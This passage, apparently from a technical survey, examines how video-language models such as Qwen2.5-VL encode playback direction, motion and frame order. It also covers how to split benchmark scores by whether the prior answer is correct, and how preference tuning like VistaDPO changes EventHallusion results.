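T V and colleagues trained probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For playback direction they used 1,300 clips of one-way processes such as pouring and melting, each with its reversal. For camera motion they used 1,600 synthetic clips that zoom in, zoom out, pan left or pan right. These are the accuracies in per cent:

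| Stage | Forward or reversed (chance 50) | Camera motion (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| Connector | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| Language layer 3 | 66.2 | 36.1 |
| Language layer 9 | 67.9 | 37.4 |
| Language layer 18 | 51.4 | 32.8 |
| Language layer 26 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

T V and colleagues conclude that the model never encodes camera motion, but that it does encode playback direction and then overrides it in the late language layers.

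The camera result is less clear-cut. At 39.3%, it is 14 points above chance, too large a difference to be luck with 320 test clips, though they describe it as barely above chance. The signal is therefore weak from the start rather than absent. The weakness may also be specific to this encoder. *What, Where, and How* found that features from the deeper layers of V-JEPA 2, which processes frames jointly, followed smooth curves as the camera's motion changed.

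A different experiment better supports the explanation that models miss the evidence. T V and colleagues cut pictures into quarters and asked questions that required more than one quarter to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48% when all four quarters appeared in one frame and 4% when they appeared one after another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and 40%, and people scored 96% and 84%. Both conditions contained the same information, so the models evidently had trouble combining it across frames.

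The 73.1% for playback direction does not show that the encoder represents direction, because the probe received a separate block of numbers for each moment, in order. The probe could therefore learn what beginnings and endings usually look like, such as an empty glass first and a full one last, even if the encoder treated every moment separately. T V and colleagues' inspection suggests that the encoder nearly does, since they found no attention in it between one pair of neighbouring frames and the next.

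Han and colleagues used a probe that pools features from all moments instead of giving each moment a fixed position. With this probe, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder scored 50.7% on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, the filtered set of forward and reversed clips. Three encoders that process frames jointly scored between 81% and 89%. The two studies used different clips, so their scores are not directly comparable. But both results make sense if Qwen's encoder passes on the frame information needed to infer direction but does not infer direction itself.

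In the language layers, T V and colleagues probed only the last visual token, which can draw on all the visual tokens before it. They warn that this makes the encoder and language-layer scores hard to compare, and treat the drop between layers 9 and 18 as their main finding. They also acknowledge that the signal may persist in a form a linear probe cannot detect.

They argue that the drop means the information was lost rather than moved to other tokens, but probing one token per layer cannot establish this, because the last visual token comes before the question and later tokens may already have picked up the information. The drop also does not show that a prior was the cause.

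Replacing the video gives more direct evidence of overriding. Swapping a real clip for random noise changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.98 with a neutral prompt, but only 0.10 with a prompt that suggested an answer. The model could therefore use the video under the neutral prompt but almost ignored it under the suggestive one. Here, though, the video was overridden by the prompt's wording rather than by a prior about what usually happens.

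### Signals that the model does not connect to its answer

A model can also answer wrongly when it has encoded the evidence and no prior overrides it. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Video-7B on simple clips of one shape moving left, right, up or down over a plain background. Linear probes recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the vision encoder, 96.5% from the connector and about 95% from the token that produces the answer. Yet the model chose the right option only 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

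A prior probably doesn't explain the error, because a circle has no usual direction of travel. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the direction but fails to connect it with the matching answer option. A wrong answer therefore doesn't establish that a prior overrode what the model encoded, even when the encoded signal is readable.

Training can reduce this kind of failure even when the encoder is frozen. Lee and colleagues trained the connector and small adapters in the language model on 100,000 synthetic videos, and accuracy on new clips of the same kind rose to 99.7%. But on cut-out images of real objects moving over natural backgrounds, the model's answers were still about 12 points less accurate than a probe of its internal state.

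Han and colleagues had no such success when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise playback direction, again with the encoder frozen. It scored 49.3% both before and after. They then tried a version of InternVideo2, an encoder that processes frames jointly. The resulting model reached 95.1% with a connector that kept the moments separate, but stayed near chance with a Q-Former, a connector that compresses the video into a fixed number of tokens. The encoder was frozen in these runs too, so success depended on what reached the language model.

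Neither study used preference tuning, but it has the same constraint when the encoder is frozen. Qwen2.5-VL's language model did not learn to compare frames in one training run, but this does not prove that it never could.

### When frames and position codes disagree

An experiment in Rahman's July 2026 temporal audit makes the order in which a model receives video frames conflict with the frames' position codes. For example, four frames of a door opening, numbered 1 to 4, might be given to the model in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, so that the door appears to close. Each frame keeps its original position code, so the codes still put the frames in the order that shows the door opening.

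The control is an ordinary reversed clip, in which the position codes match the order in which the frames arrive. It has the same frames and written timestamps, so only the position codes differ. The table shows the percentage of the time that two four-billion-parameter models named each event on two TVBench tasks. Chance is 25% for direction of movement and 50% for change of scene.

| Task | Model | Codes match: reversed event | Codes conflict: reversed event | Codes conflict: forward event |
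|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | Qwen3-VL-4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| | Molmo2-4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Change of scene | Qwen3-VL-4B | 78 | 69 | 31 |
| | Molmo2-4B | 78 | 13 | 88 |

Qwen3-VL mostly keeps reporting the reversed event, while Molmo2 switches to the forward event and names it almost as often as when it sees the original clip. A standard audit would miss this difference because both model families score about 20 percentage points higher on TempCompass with the full clip than with a single frame.

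Molmo2 puts the frames in the order given by the codes. It has not missed the contents of the frames, since it describes the same reversed frames fairly well when the codes match. A prior cannot explain the switch to forward answers, because it would favour the forward event just as much in the control. Counting every forward answer as a prior-driven error would misdiagnose the model.

The opposite conflict, with the frames running forwards and the codes backwards, supports this explanation. Molmo2-4B answered only 31% of TempCompass questions about attribute changes correctly, compared with 87% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The codes led Molmo2 away from the usual event.

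Rahman also used probes to find where information about order appears in Qwen3-VL-4B. Given the tokens of a single frame, a probe could identify that frame's place in the clip 27% of the time at the input to layer 3 and 84% of the time by layer 20, compared with about 10% by chance. A weak signal at the start of the language model therefore doesn't prove that the model has missed the order, because later layers can build a representation of it.

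When the frames were in normal order but their codes were reversed, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 18%, yet the model's overall TempCompass score fell only from 70.3% to 65.5%. Much of the information the model uses to answer must be in a form this probe does not detect.

Frames and position codes agree in ordinary use, so Rahman presents the conflict between them as a diagnostic, not an estimate of how often models fail on natural video.

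### Signals that weaken before the answer

In October 2026, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, followed order information through the language model without training a probe. They took 50 clips from TempCompass with yes/no questions whose answers flip when the clip is reversed. For each layer $\ell$, they compared the model's internal vector $h_\ell$ at the last token of the prompt for the two versions:

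$$\tau_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{forward}} - h_\ell^{\text{reversed}}, \qquad \hat\tau_\ell = \frac{\lVert \tau_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{forward}} \rVert}$$

Double bars denote vector length, so $\hat\tau_\ell$ measures how much reversal changes the model's state relative to its size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, this value peaks at layer 20 and then declines. The peak is much smaller when the question is whether the clip was filmed indoors or whether a week has seven days. Preventing the last token from attending to earlier tokens lowers the probability of the correct answer more in layers near the peak than in other layers.

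This complicates REVEAL's account of the same model. The last visual token no longer reveals playback direction at layer 18, but two layers later the effect of reversal is strongest at the token that produces the answer. Shin and colleagues also found that the difference grows steadily in the text tokens. Information about order may therefore have moved from the visual tokens to the text tokens instead of disappearing.

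They then tried to restore the weakened signal. Their method takes the difference at the peak layer, $\tau_{\text{peak}}$, and adds it to the last token in every later layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \gamma\, \frac{\hat\tau_\ell}{\hat\tau_{\text{peak}}}\, \tau_{\text{peak}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the overall strength, and the fraction makes the addition smaller in layers where the measured difference is smaller. The method needs no training, but the model has to process the reversed clip as well, up to the peak layer. Accuracy rose on three temporal benchmarks:

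| Model | TempCompass | TVBench | AoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 → 75.6 | 44.6 → 46.6 | 54.5 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 → 78.0 | 49.9 → 52.6 | 56.6 → 59.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.9 → 73.6 | 57.2 → 58.3 | 54.6 → 56.6 |

Adding the difference vector raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's TempCompass scores by 6.6 points on attribute changes and 3.9 on the order of events, but lowered its score on actions by 1.7. Subtracting the vector lowered scores by 36 points on attribute changes and 27 on order, but by less than one on actions. The difference vector therefore carries information about order that the model can use.

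It is less certain that fading causes many wrong answers. The overall gain on TempCompass amounts to only about 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors. The ratio $\hat\tau_\ell$ can also fall without a loss of signal, because internal vectors tend to grow longer in later layers, which lowers the ratio even if the difference stays the same size.

Another reason for doubt is Gemma4-12B, whose peak is at layer 46 of 48. That leaves almost no later layers in which fading could occur, yet the method still raised the model's TempCompass score by 1.8 points. The method may work partly like contrastive decoding, by exaggerating whatever distinguishes the clip from its reversal.

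Shin and colleagues also do not show that a prior replaces the weakened signal, though one seems to in one of their examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a sunrise clip as a sunset whether it was played forward or backward, and described both versions correctly once the signal was restored. Showing that this is typical would require checking which wrong answers the later layers favour across many clips.

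All these measurements of internal signals come from open models, mostly with 12 billion parameters or fewer, because outside researchers cannot inspect closed ones. They cover camera motion, direction and order, and none tests whether a model that answers "riding" for a video of pushing still encodes the pushing internally. Researchers could test this by training a probe on counterfactual pairs and comparing its accuracy with that of the model's answers, before and after preference tuning.

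## How to split a score by whether the prior gives the right answer

A tester who has only a model's answers cannot train probes on it, but can still learn a good deal about what preference tuning changed by scoring prior-consistent and prior-violating items separately, before and after the tuning. Accuracy on prior-violating items should rise if the model makes better use of the clip, but should fall if the tuning only strengthened its prior, even when the overall score goes up.

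### Labelling the items

Human votes are the simplest source of labels. Asking people to predict the answer from the question alone, without the clip, would work better than asking whether the clip is rare. Votes on rarity, like those behind EventHallusion, do not show which answer to a question is more likely under the prior. People's predictions may still differ from the model's prior, which depends on its training data.

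The blind condition measures the model's prior. A model may refuse to answer when it gets no picture, so the prompt has to ask for a guess. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a study of still images, uses the same prompt with and without the picture, including an instruction to make a best guess if no image is visible. Any difference between the two answers must then come from the picture, not the wording.

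Blind answers can still be misleading, because they may reflect a tendency to say "yes". In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (July 2026), Chen, Hu and Luo tested two models on pairs of still images from *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). One image in each pair is ordinary, such as a dog with one head, and the other breaks an expectation, such as a dog with two. Each question asked whether the ordinary answer was correct rather than the unusual one, and was then repeated with the two answers swapped. With the ordinary answer first, both models' blind answers favoured it on 99.1% of questions. With the unusual answer first, Qwen3-VL-32B favoured the ordinary answer on only 57.4% of questions and LLaVA-1.6-34B on 46.5%. On roughly half of the questions, the first blind answer therefore reflected a tendency to say "yes" rather than an expectation about what is ordinary.

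A tester can avoid this mistake by asking each yes/no question both ways and labelling an item only if the blind answers agree. The labels also depend on the blank input used. When Chen, Hu and Luo gave Qwen3-VL-32B a white image instead of no image, its preferred answer stayed the same in 87.4% of cases, so about one label in eight would change. Because blind labels are specific to one model, they are better suited to comparing a base model with its tuned version than to ranking unrelated models.

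Labels can also come from the way the tester builds the items. Reversing a clip, for example, flips the correct answer to some questions. Kim and colleagues find such questions with a script that swaps words such as "open" and "close" in the correct option and keeps the item if the result exactly matches another option. This produced 1,350 items from five benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-4B gave the same answer to a clip and its reversal on 46.1% of them.

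This method establishes which answer is correct for each clip, but not which answer the prior favours. Kim and colleagues ran the same test on 811 items with mirrored clips, and Qwen3-VL-4B gave the same answer for the original and mirrored clips on 50.9% of them. Most scenes have no usual left and right, so a model can repeat an answer even when its prior favours neither answer. A blind run can confirm that the original clip is the expected one.

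Whatever the source of the labels, they should be fixed on the base model before tuning. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to every question, with or without the clip, and tuning turns every answer into "no". If the items are labeled separately for each model, using its own blind answers, both models score 100% on prior-consistent items and 0% on prior-violating ones, so tuning seems to have changed nothing. With the base model's labels, tuning lowers the score on prior-consistent items from 100% to 0% and raises the score on prior-violating items from 0% to 100%.

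A similar problem arises when a tester uses a model's results to select items and then reports that model's results on them. Rahman used one model family to select questions that a model could answer only from several frames, then tested the other family on them. The main pattern still appeared.

### A two-choice model

A simple model shows why the split matters. Suppose every question has two options. The video-language model reads the clip correctly with probability $s$ and then gives the right answer. Otherwise it gives the prior's answer with probability $g$ and the other answer with probability $1-g$. Its accuracy on prior-consistent and prior-violating items is

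$$A_{\text{con}} = s + (1-s)\,g, \qquad A_{\text{vio}} = s + (1-s)(1-g)$$

The two accuracies add up to $1+s$, because $g$ cancels out. A tester can therefore estimate both quantities from the scores:

$$s = A_{\text{con}} + A_{\text{vio}} - 1, \qquad g = \frac{1 - A_{\text{vio}}}{1-s}$$

Take a model that reads 40% of clips correctly and otherwise gives the prior's answer 70% of the time. It scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$ on prior-consistent items and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ on prior-violating ones. The table compares three ways in which tuning could change it:

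| | Before tuning | Stronger prior | Better reading | Weaker prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $g$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Prior-consistent items | 82.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Prior-violating items | 58.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Test with 80% prior-consistent items | 77.2 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| Test with 50% prior-consistent items | 70.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
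| Test with 20% prior-consistent items | 62.8 | 55.6 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

With the stronger prior, the score on a test with 80% prior-consistent items rises from 77.2% to 84.4%, though the model reads no more clips correctly than before. Increasing the share of clips it reads correctly from 40% to 50% raises the same score by only 3.8 points. A developer who compared these two tuned models by their average scores would wrongly pick the one with the stronger prior. On a test with mostly prior-violating items, weakening the prior raises the score more than learning to read more clips does.

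Psychologists use the same equations. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* uses them to separate people's deliberate use of their own viewpoint from automatic interference by someone else's. The approach goes back to Larry Jacoby, who in 1991 used a similar calculation to separate conscious recollection from a feeling of familiarity in memory tests. It assumes the two processes are independent, which critics have disputed.

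*Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes how Jacoby defended this assumption. If the processes are separate, some conditions should change one estimate but not the other. In a review of 20 studies, conditions such as divided attention changed the recollection estimate by 0.24 on average and the familiarity estimate by only 0.002. The same check would work for video. Blurring the frames should lower $s$ without changing $g$. If both change, the two numbers do not measure separate things.

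### When the assumptions fail

The two-choice model assumes that clips in both sets are equally easy to read. Reversed and impossible clips are often harder. Let $s_{\text{con}}$ and $s_{\text{vio}}$ be the probabilities of reading a clip correctly in each set. The estimate of $s$ then comes out as

$$A_{\text{con}} + A_{\text{vio}} - 1 = (1-g)\,s_{\text{con}} + g\,s_{\text{vio}}$$

This estimate is a weighted average whose weights depend on the prior. If the model uses the video on 60% of prior-consistent clips and 30% of prior-violating ones, lowering $g$ from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.39. Tuning that only weakened the prior would therefore seem to improve the model's use of video.

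Another assumption is that the model either reads a clip or learns nothing from it. Real evidence comes in degrees, as in the *HII-DPO* formula. Research on human reasoning shows how this can mislead. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, discuss an experiment in which people judged whether arguments were logically valid:

| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
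|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 86% | 61% | 25 points |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 68% | 32% | 36 points |

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* concludes that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but accept believable conclusions more readily. It bases this on people's confidence ratings, which fall on a single curve for believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the two-choice model, the difference between the acceptance rates equals $s$, so people would seem to reason better about conclusions they don't believe. A video model that tuning has made less inclined to say "yes" could produce the same misleading result.

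If evidence is graded, it is again unclear whether a model missed an event or detected it but answered from the prior. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* points out that a change in the evidence and a change in the threshold for saying "yes" can fit the same answers equally well. The split can therefore show that the prior affects a model's answers, but not whether it affects the evidence or the threshold.

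With more than two options, the formulas need a small change. If there are $K$ options and the model spreads its other guesses evenly,

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{con}} + (K-1)\,A_{\text{vio}} - 1}{K-1}$$

### What to report

A before-and-after comparison needs these numbers:

- **Both accuracies**, $A_{\text{con}}$ and $A_{\text{vio}}$, for the base model and the tuned one.
- **The change in each**, $\Delta_{\text{con}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{vio}}$.
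- **The difference between the changes**, $D = \Delta_{\text{vio}} - \Delta_{\text{con}}$.
- **The prior-answer share of errors** on prior-violating items, before and after.

In the example above, $D$ is −24 points for the stronger prior, +4 for better reading and +24 for the weaker prior. A negative value is therefore a warning sign, but a large positive value doesn't prove better vision. The two changes have to be considered together, because both are positive when the model reads more clips, but they are equal and opposite when only the prior changes.

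Rotello and Heit make a related point about the gap between the two accuracies. In the experiment on arguments, people were right 77% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 54% when they conflicted, but believability did not affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. The gap measures how strongly belief affects the answers, not how well people reason or how well a model recognizes what happens in a video.

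The prior-answer share of errors measures how often a model's wrong answers match its blind answer. Chen, Hu and Luo measured it for still images and called the pattern "directed prior attraction". On four-option questions about the unusual images, Qwen3-VL-32B made 77 errors, and 70.1% of them matched its blind answer. LLaVA-1.6-34B made 100 errors, and 77.0% matched. If the errors were random, at most a third would match. The corresponding shares for yes/no questions are 90.4% and 91.6%, but these are much less informative because, with only two options, a wrong answer matches the blind answer whenever the blind answer was wrong.

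These results may not carry over to video, where a model can also fall back on its prior because the sampler skipped the event. But they show how much the definition of the "prior's answer" matters. Defining it as the correct answer for the ordinary image, instead of the model's own blind answer, raises the share of Qwen3-VL-32B's 77 errors that match it from 70.1% to 85.7%.

The share should also come with the number of errors. Chen, Hu and Luo propose a correction that subtracts a model's blind scores, as visual contrastive decoding does, but changes the answer only when the result clearly favours another option. It lowered the share of Qwen3-VL-32B's errors that name the ordinary answer from 85.7% to 69.5%. The number of these errors fell from 66 to 41, but other errors rose from 11 to 18, which accounts for part of the fall in the share.

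The two-choice model, extended to several options, predicts what the share should be:

$$\text{expected share} = \frac{A_{\text{con}} - s}{1 - A_{\text{vio}}}$$

This lets us test the assumptions on published scores. InternVL3.5 scored 96.7% on TheaterBench's normal clips and 28.8% on its surreal ones, which implies a share of 96.9%. The actual share was 97.0%. The fit is much worse for GPT-5.4 on CDH-Bench, where scores of 94.7% and 58.9% imply a share of 91% but the actual share was 73%. Counting is probably the reason, since only 54% of GPT-5.4's errors on unusual counts named the ordinary number, compared with 86% to 88% of its errors on unusual relations and attributes. Six fingers on a hand are probably harder to count than five, which would make the unusual set harder to read than the normal one.

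### Response bias and ceilings

A change in response bias can look like a change in the influence of the prior. *CDH-Bench* asks the same yes/no question about both images in a pair, such as whether a mouth has two rows of teeth and not three. The answer is usually "yes" for the ordinary image and "no" for the unusual one. The benchmark's developers suggest that a cautious model may say "no" more often, which narrows the gap between the two scores without any better use of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% on ordinary images and 90.3% on unusual ones, which taken alone would suggest that its prior had no effect. But 87.7% was the lowest score on ordinary images among the eight main models, and when the questions had four options, Gemini scored 89.0% on ordinary images and 81.7% on unusual ones.

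The same thing can happen when a method changes a model. Chen, Hu and Luo tested REVIS, which adjusts a model's internal vectors to reduce hallucinations, on LLaVA-1.6-34B. On yes/no questions, it raised accuracy by 14.8 points on unusual images and lowered it by 3.0 points on ordinary ones. But all 43 answers it changed went from "yes" to "no". On multiple-choice questions, where the model can't answer "no", accuracy on the unusual images fell by 1.3 points.

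A tester can guard against this by balancing "yes" and "no" answers within each set. For a clip of a man riding a bicycle and another of him pushing it, asking both "Is he riding it?" and "Is he pushing it?" gives each clip one "yes" and one "no". A general shift towards "no" then helps on half the items in each set and hurts on the other half. EventHallusion does not balance its answers this way.

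Ceiling effects mainly affect prior-consistent items. Qwen3-VL-32B already answered 96.5% of the multiple-choice questions about ordinary images correctly, so no method could add more than 3.5 points there. A stronger prior would then appear almost entirely as a loss on prior-violating items, so the overall score would seem less misleading than on a harder test.

The meaning of a change in points also depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, but the same increase in odds raises a score of 95% only to 96.6%. Testers can report changes in odds as well as in points, or use prior-consistent items that the base model often gets wrong.

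### Descriptions that leave things out

Free descriptions complicate this further, because a model can hallucinate less by describing less. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about a clip, four of them false. Tuning then teaches it to drop the four sentences it is least sure of, three of which are false. The share of false sentences falls from 40% to 17% (one in six), although the model has learned nothing new about the clip and now leaves out a true sentence.

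Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, measure both sides of this trade-off. They compare model descriptions of 500 videos with detailed human ones. GPT-4o checks whether the human description supports each sentence, and any unsupported sentence costs 1 point. Each pair of actions in the wrong order costs 0.1. In simplified form, the score is

$$\text{hallucination cost} = \frac{u + 0.1\,r}{(n-d) + 0.1\,\dfrac{d(d-1)}{2}} \times 100$$

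$u$ is the number of unsupported sentences, $r$ the number of action pairs in the wrong order, $n$ the total number of sentences and $d$ the number of supported sentences about actions. The denominator is the highest possible cost. The resulting percentage can exceed the share of sentences that are unsupported. For ten sentences with $d = 6$, $u = 3$ and $r = 1$, the cost is $3.1 / 5.5$, or 56%, although only 30% of the sentences are unsupported.

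Rawal and colleagues measure omissions by swapping the two descriptions and checking whether the model's description supports each human sentence. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 59% without DPO and 45% with it, close to GPT-4o's 44%. But the DPO version's omission cost was 85%, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the DPO version avoids uncertain content and often misses important details. That could explain much of its lower hallucination cost. However, the model may also have omitted a lot before DPO, so one would have to compare both versions' omission costs to attribute the omissions to DPO.

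When a clip violates the prior, a tester can sort the model's descriptions by whether they report the unusual event, the usual event, or neither. If tuning replaces reports of the usual event with descriptions that mention neither, the model hallucinates less, but only an increase in reports of the unusual event is evidence of better perception.

The judge has to stay the same throughout. Rawal and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with four other language models as judges, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 or higher. But two judges can rank models alike and still differ in strictness, so if one scored the base model and a stricter one scored the tuned model, the difference between the scores would be meaningless. Saving the base model's descriptions and rescoring them with the new judge solves this.

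### How precise the scores are

Splitting a test leaves fewer items in each part. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

EventHallusion has 114 questions about rare clips. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/114}$, or about 4.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 questions.

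Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, because most of their answers usually agree. Only the items on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Let $b$ be the number of items that go from wrong to right after tuning and $c$ the number that go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

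If tuning makes no real difference, each changed item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test computes the probability $p$ of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Here are two cases with 114 questions:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change | Standard error | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | +6.1 points | 4.2 points | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1 | +6.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.04 |

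The evidence for the same gain is much stronger when the model gets hardly any items wrong that it previously got right. Average scores don't show how many such items there are, so developers should publish the model's answer to each item.

The difference between the changes needs its own test. Suppose accuracy rises by 6.1 points on prior-violating items and 2.0 points on prior-consistent ones, each with a standard error of 2.6. Only the larger gain is significant. But the gains differ by 4.1 points, and if the two sets are independent, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.6^2}$, or about 3.7, so chance could easily account for it.

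When items come in matched pairs, or several questions share a clip, the errors are not independent. Chen, Hu and Luo handle this by resampling whole image pairs with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. Their correction raised Qwen3-VL-32B's multiple-choice accuracy by 7.8 points on unusual images, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 12.2. On ordinary images the change was 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.0. Computing $D$ for each resample would also give an interval for the difference.

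Training adds random variation that these intervals don't include. Chen, Hu and Luo refitted a version of their correction on ten splits of the data, and its gain on unusual images ranged from 6.5 to 9.1 points. That correction has only 13 adjustable parameters, while preference tuning usually adjusts millions or more. A small change in $D$ from a single training run is therefore weak evidence about the tuning method.

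## Preference-tuned models scored by type of event

Showing where preference tuning helps requires scores for a base model and its tuned version on the same groups of questions. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for two open models with seven billion parameters, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA. It compares each base model with versions tuned by Hound-DPO, an earlier method, and by VistaDPO, the paper's own method. The tests are EventHallusion, scored separately for each group of questions, and VideoHallucer.

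### What each method chooses and rejects

Hound-DPO, introduced in 2024, applies ordinary DPO to video. Both answers in a pair are about the same clip, so the model can learn from the text alone.

VistaDPO pairs each chosen answer with two rejected ones. The first is close to the clip but gets an action, a place or the order of events wrong, and it has a weight of 0.7. The second is unrelated to the clip and has a weight of 0.3. For a clip of a woman pushing a bicycle, the first could be "She is riding it" and the second "She is chopping onions".

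VistaDPO also compares visual inputs at three levels:

- **Whole video.** The right video is preferred to an unrelated one from the same training batch.
- **Clip.** The segment that shows the event is preferred to a segment that doesn't.
- **Object.** A key frame is preferred to the same frame with the important object masked.

A further term compares answers token by token, so that a single wrong word, such as "before" instead of "after", can count. The full loss is

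$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The visual terms are meant to make the chosen answer depend on the right footage, but Huang and colleagues' printed equation pairs the chosen answer with the right video and the rejected answer with the wrong one. If their code does the same, a model could lower these terms using the text alone, because the answer changes along with the video.

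The training set has about 7,200 questions on 3,878 videos, for which annotators marked the relevant times, frames and objects. Around 1,200 of the questions are about actions and only 200 are about sequences, so the method provides little direct training on the order of events.

### EventHallusion scores by group

These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Rare, yes/no | Mixed, yes/no | Misleading, yes/no | Rare, description | Mixed, description |
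|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 30.7 | 57.5 | 41.2 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| with Hound-DPO | 35.9 | 15.5 | 63.7 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| with VistaDPO | 50.9 | 62.2 | 95.1 | 14.9 | 10.4 |
| PLLaVA | 45.6 | 58.5 | 81.4 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| with Hound-DPO | 47.4 | 24.9 | 83.3 | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| with VistaDPO | 55.3 | 62.2 | 97.1 | 23.6 | 6.2 |

VistaDPO helps most on the misleading group, in which an ordinary clip comes with a question about a different ordinary event. Video-LLaVA gains 55 correct answers there, 23 in the rare group and 9 in the mixed group. PLLaVA gains 16, 11 and 7.

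The groups differ in how rare the filmed event is, but nearly all the questions are prior-violating, meaning that the prior favours the wrong answer. In the misleading group the event is ordinary, but the prior still favours the wrong answer because a person near a bicycle is usually riding it and this one is repairing a wheel. The prior is also wrong for most questions about rare clips, and in the mixed group it favours "no accident" when there was one. There are therefore too few prior-consistent items to tell whether VistaDPO helps mainly where the prior is right.

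VistaDPO helped less on rare clips than on ordinary ones, and starting scores do not explain the difference. It multiplied Video-LLaVA's odds of a right answer by 28 on the misleading group and by 2.3 on the rare group. For PLLaVA, the factors are 7.6 and 1.5. One plausible reason is that a model can reject "riding" once it recognises a wheel repair, which is a familiar event, but to reject "walking" for a sheep on a skateboard it has to recognise something unfamiliar.

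Even after tuning with VistaDPO, the two models correctly answer 58 and 63 of the 114 questions about rare clips, roughly what random guessing would give. If the correct answer to most of those questions is "no", as ShareGPT4Video's scores suggest, a model that always answered "no" would do better.

The small gains on the mixed group are doubtful. Huang and colleagues list lower mixed scores for the base models than Zhang and colleagues do in the version of their paper that calls this group "Interleave". Video-LLaVA scores 57.5% in Huang and 67.4% in Zhang, and PLLaVA scores 58.5% and 68.9%, while the rare and misleading scores are the same in both. The questions or the scoring may have changed between versions. Against the higher figures, VistaDPO's 62.2% would be a loss of five to seven points.

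A rise in all three groups would not prove that a model was using the video better. A model could get full marks on two of the groups without the video by answering "yes" to the general question about the mixed clips and "no" to the specific questions in the misleading group. Running the tuned models in the blind condition would show how much of VistaDPO's gain depends on the clips.

### Why Hound-DPO's mixed score fell

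Hound-DPO raised both models' scores on the rare and misleading groups but cut their mixed scores by 42 and 34 points. The mixed questions need a "yes" and most of the others need a "no", so the likely explanation is that the tuned models answer "no" more often.

The misleading group gives an estimate of how large a general shift towards "no" would be. Hound-DPO multiplied Video-LLaVA's odds of answering "no" in that group by 2.5. The same shift would lower its score on the mixed questions from 57.5% to about 35%. The score actually fell to 15.5%, so the shift would account for roughly half of the drop. PLLaVA's odds of answering "no" in the misleading group rose by a factor of only 1.14. That would lower its mixed score from 58.5% to 55%, but the score actually fell to 24.9%. A general shift towards "no" therefore explains part of the fall for Video-LLaVA and very little of it for PLLaVA.

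On the 193 mixed clips, Video-LLaVA's correct "yes" answers fell from 111 to 30 after tuning, while its descriptions that mention the unexpected event rose from 14 to 18. PLLaVA's correct answers fell from 113 to 48, and its descriptions that mention the event rose from 6 to 8. The tuned models do not seem to be worse at detecting the events, so something about the accident question itself must have caused the drop in correct answers.

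Other models also deny events that they can describe. *Tarsier2* (2025), which introduced a video model of the same name, reports scores for LLaVA-Video-72B on the "Interleave" version. LLaVA-Video-72B answered only 23 of the 193 questions correctly but mentioned the unexpected event in 69 descriptions. The question tests judgement as well as perception, and the model may not classify a startled child or a dropped piece of dough as an "accident or anything unexpected".

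Hound-DPO may also have strengthened the models' prior that exercise routines and cooking go smoothly, which favours answering "no". That would be a clear case of preference tuning making a model worse on prior-violating items, and a blind run before and after tuning would test this explanation. Alternatively, the tuned models may no longer begin their replies to this question with "yes" or "no", which the scoring would count as wrong. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

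### Descriptions of unusual events

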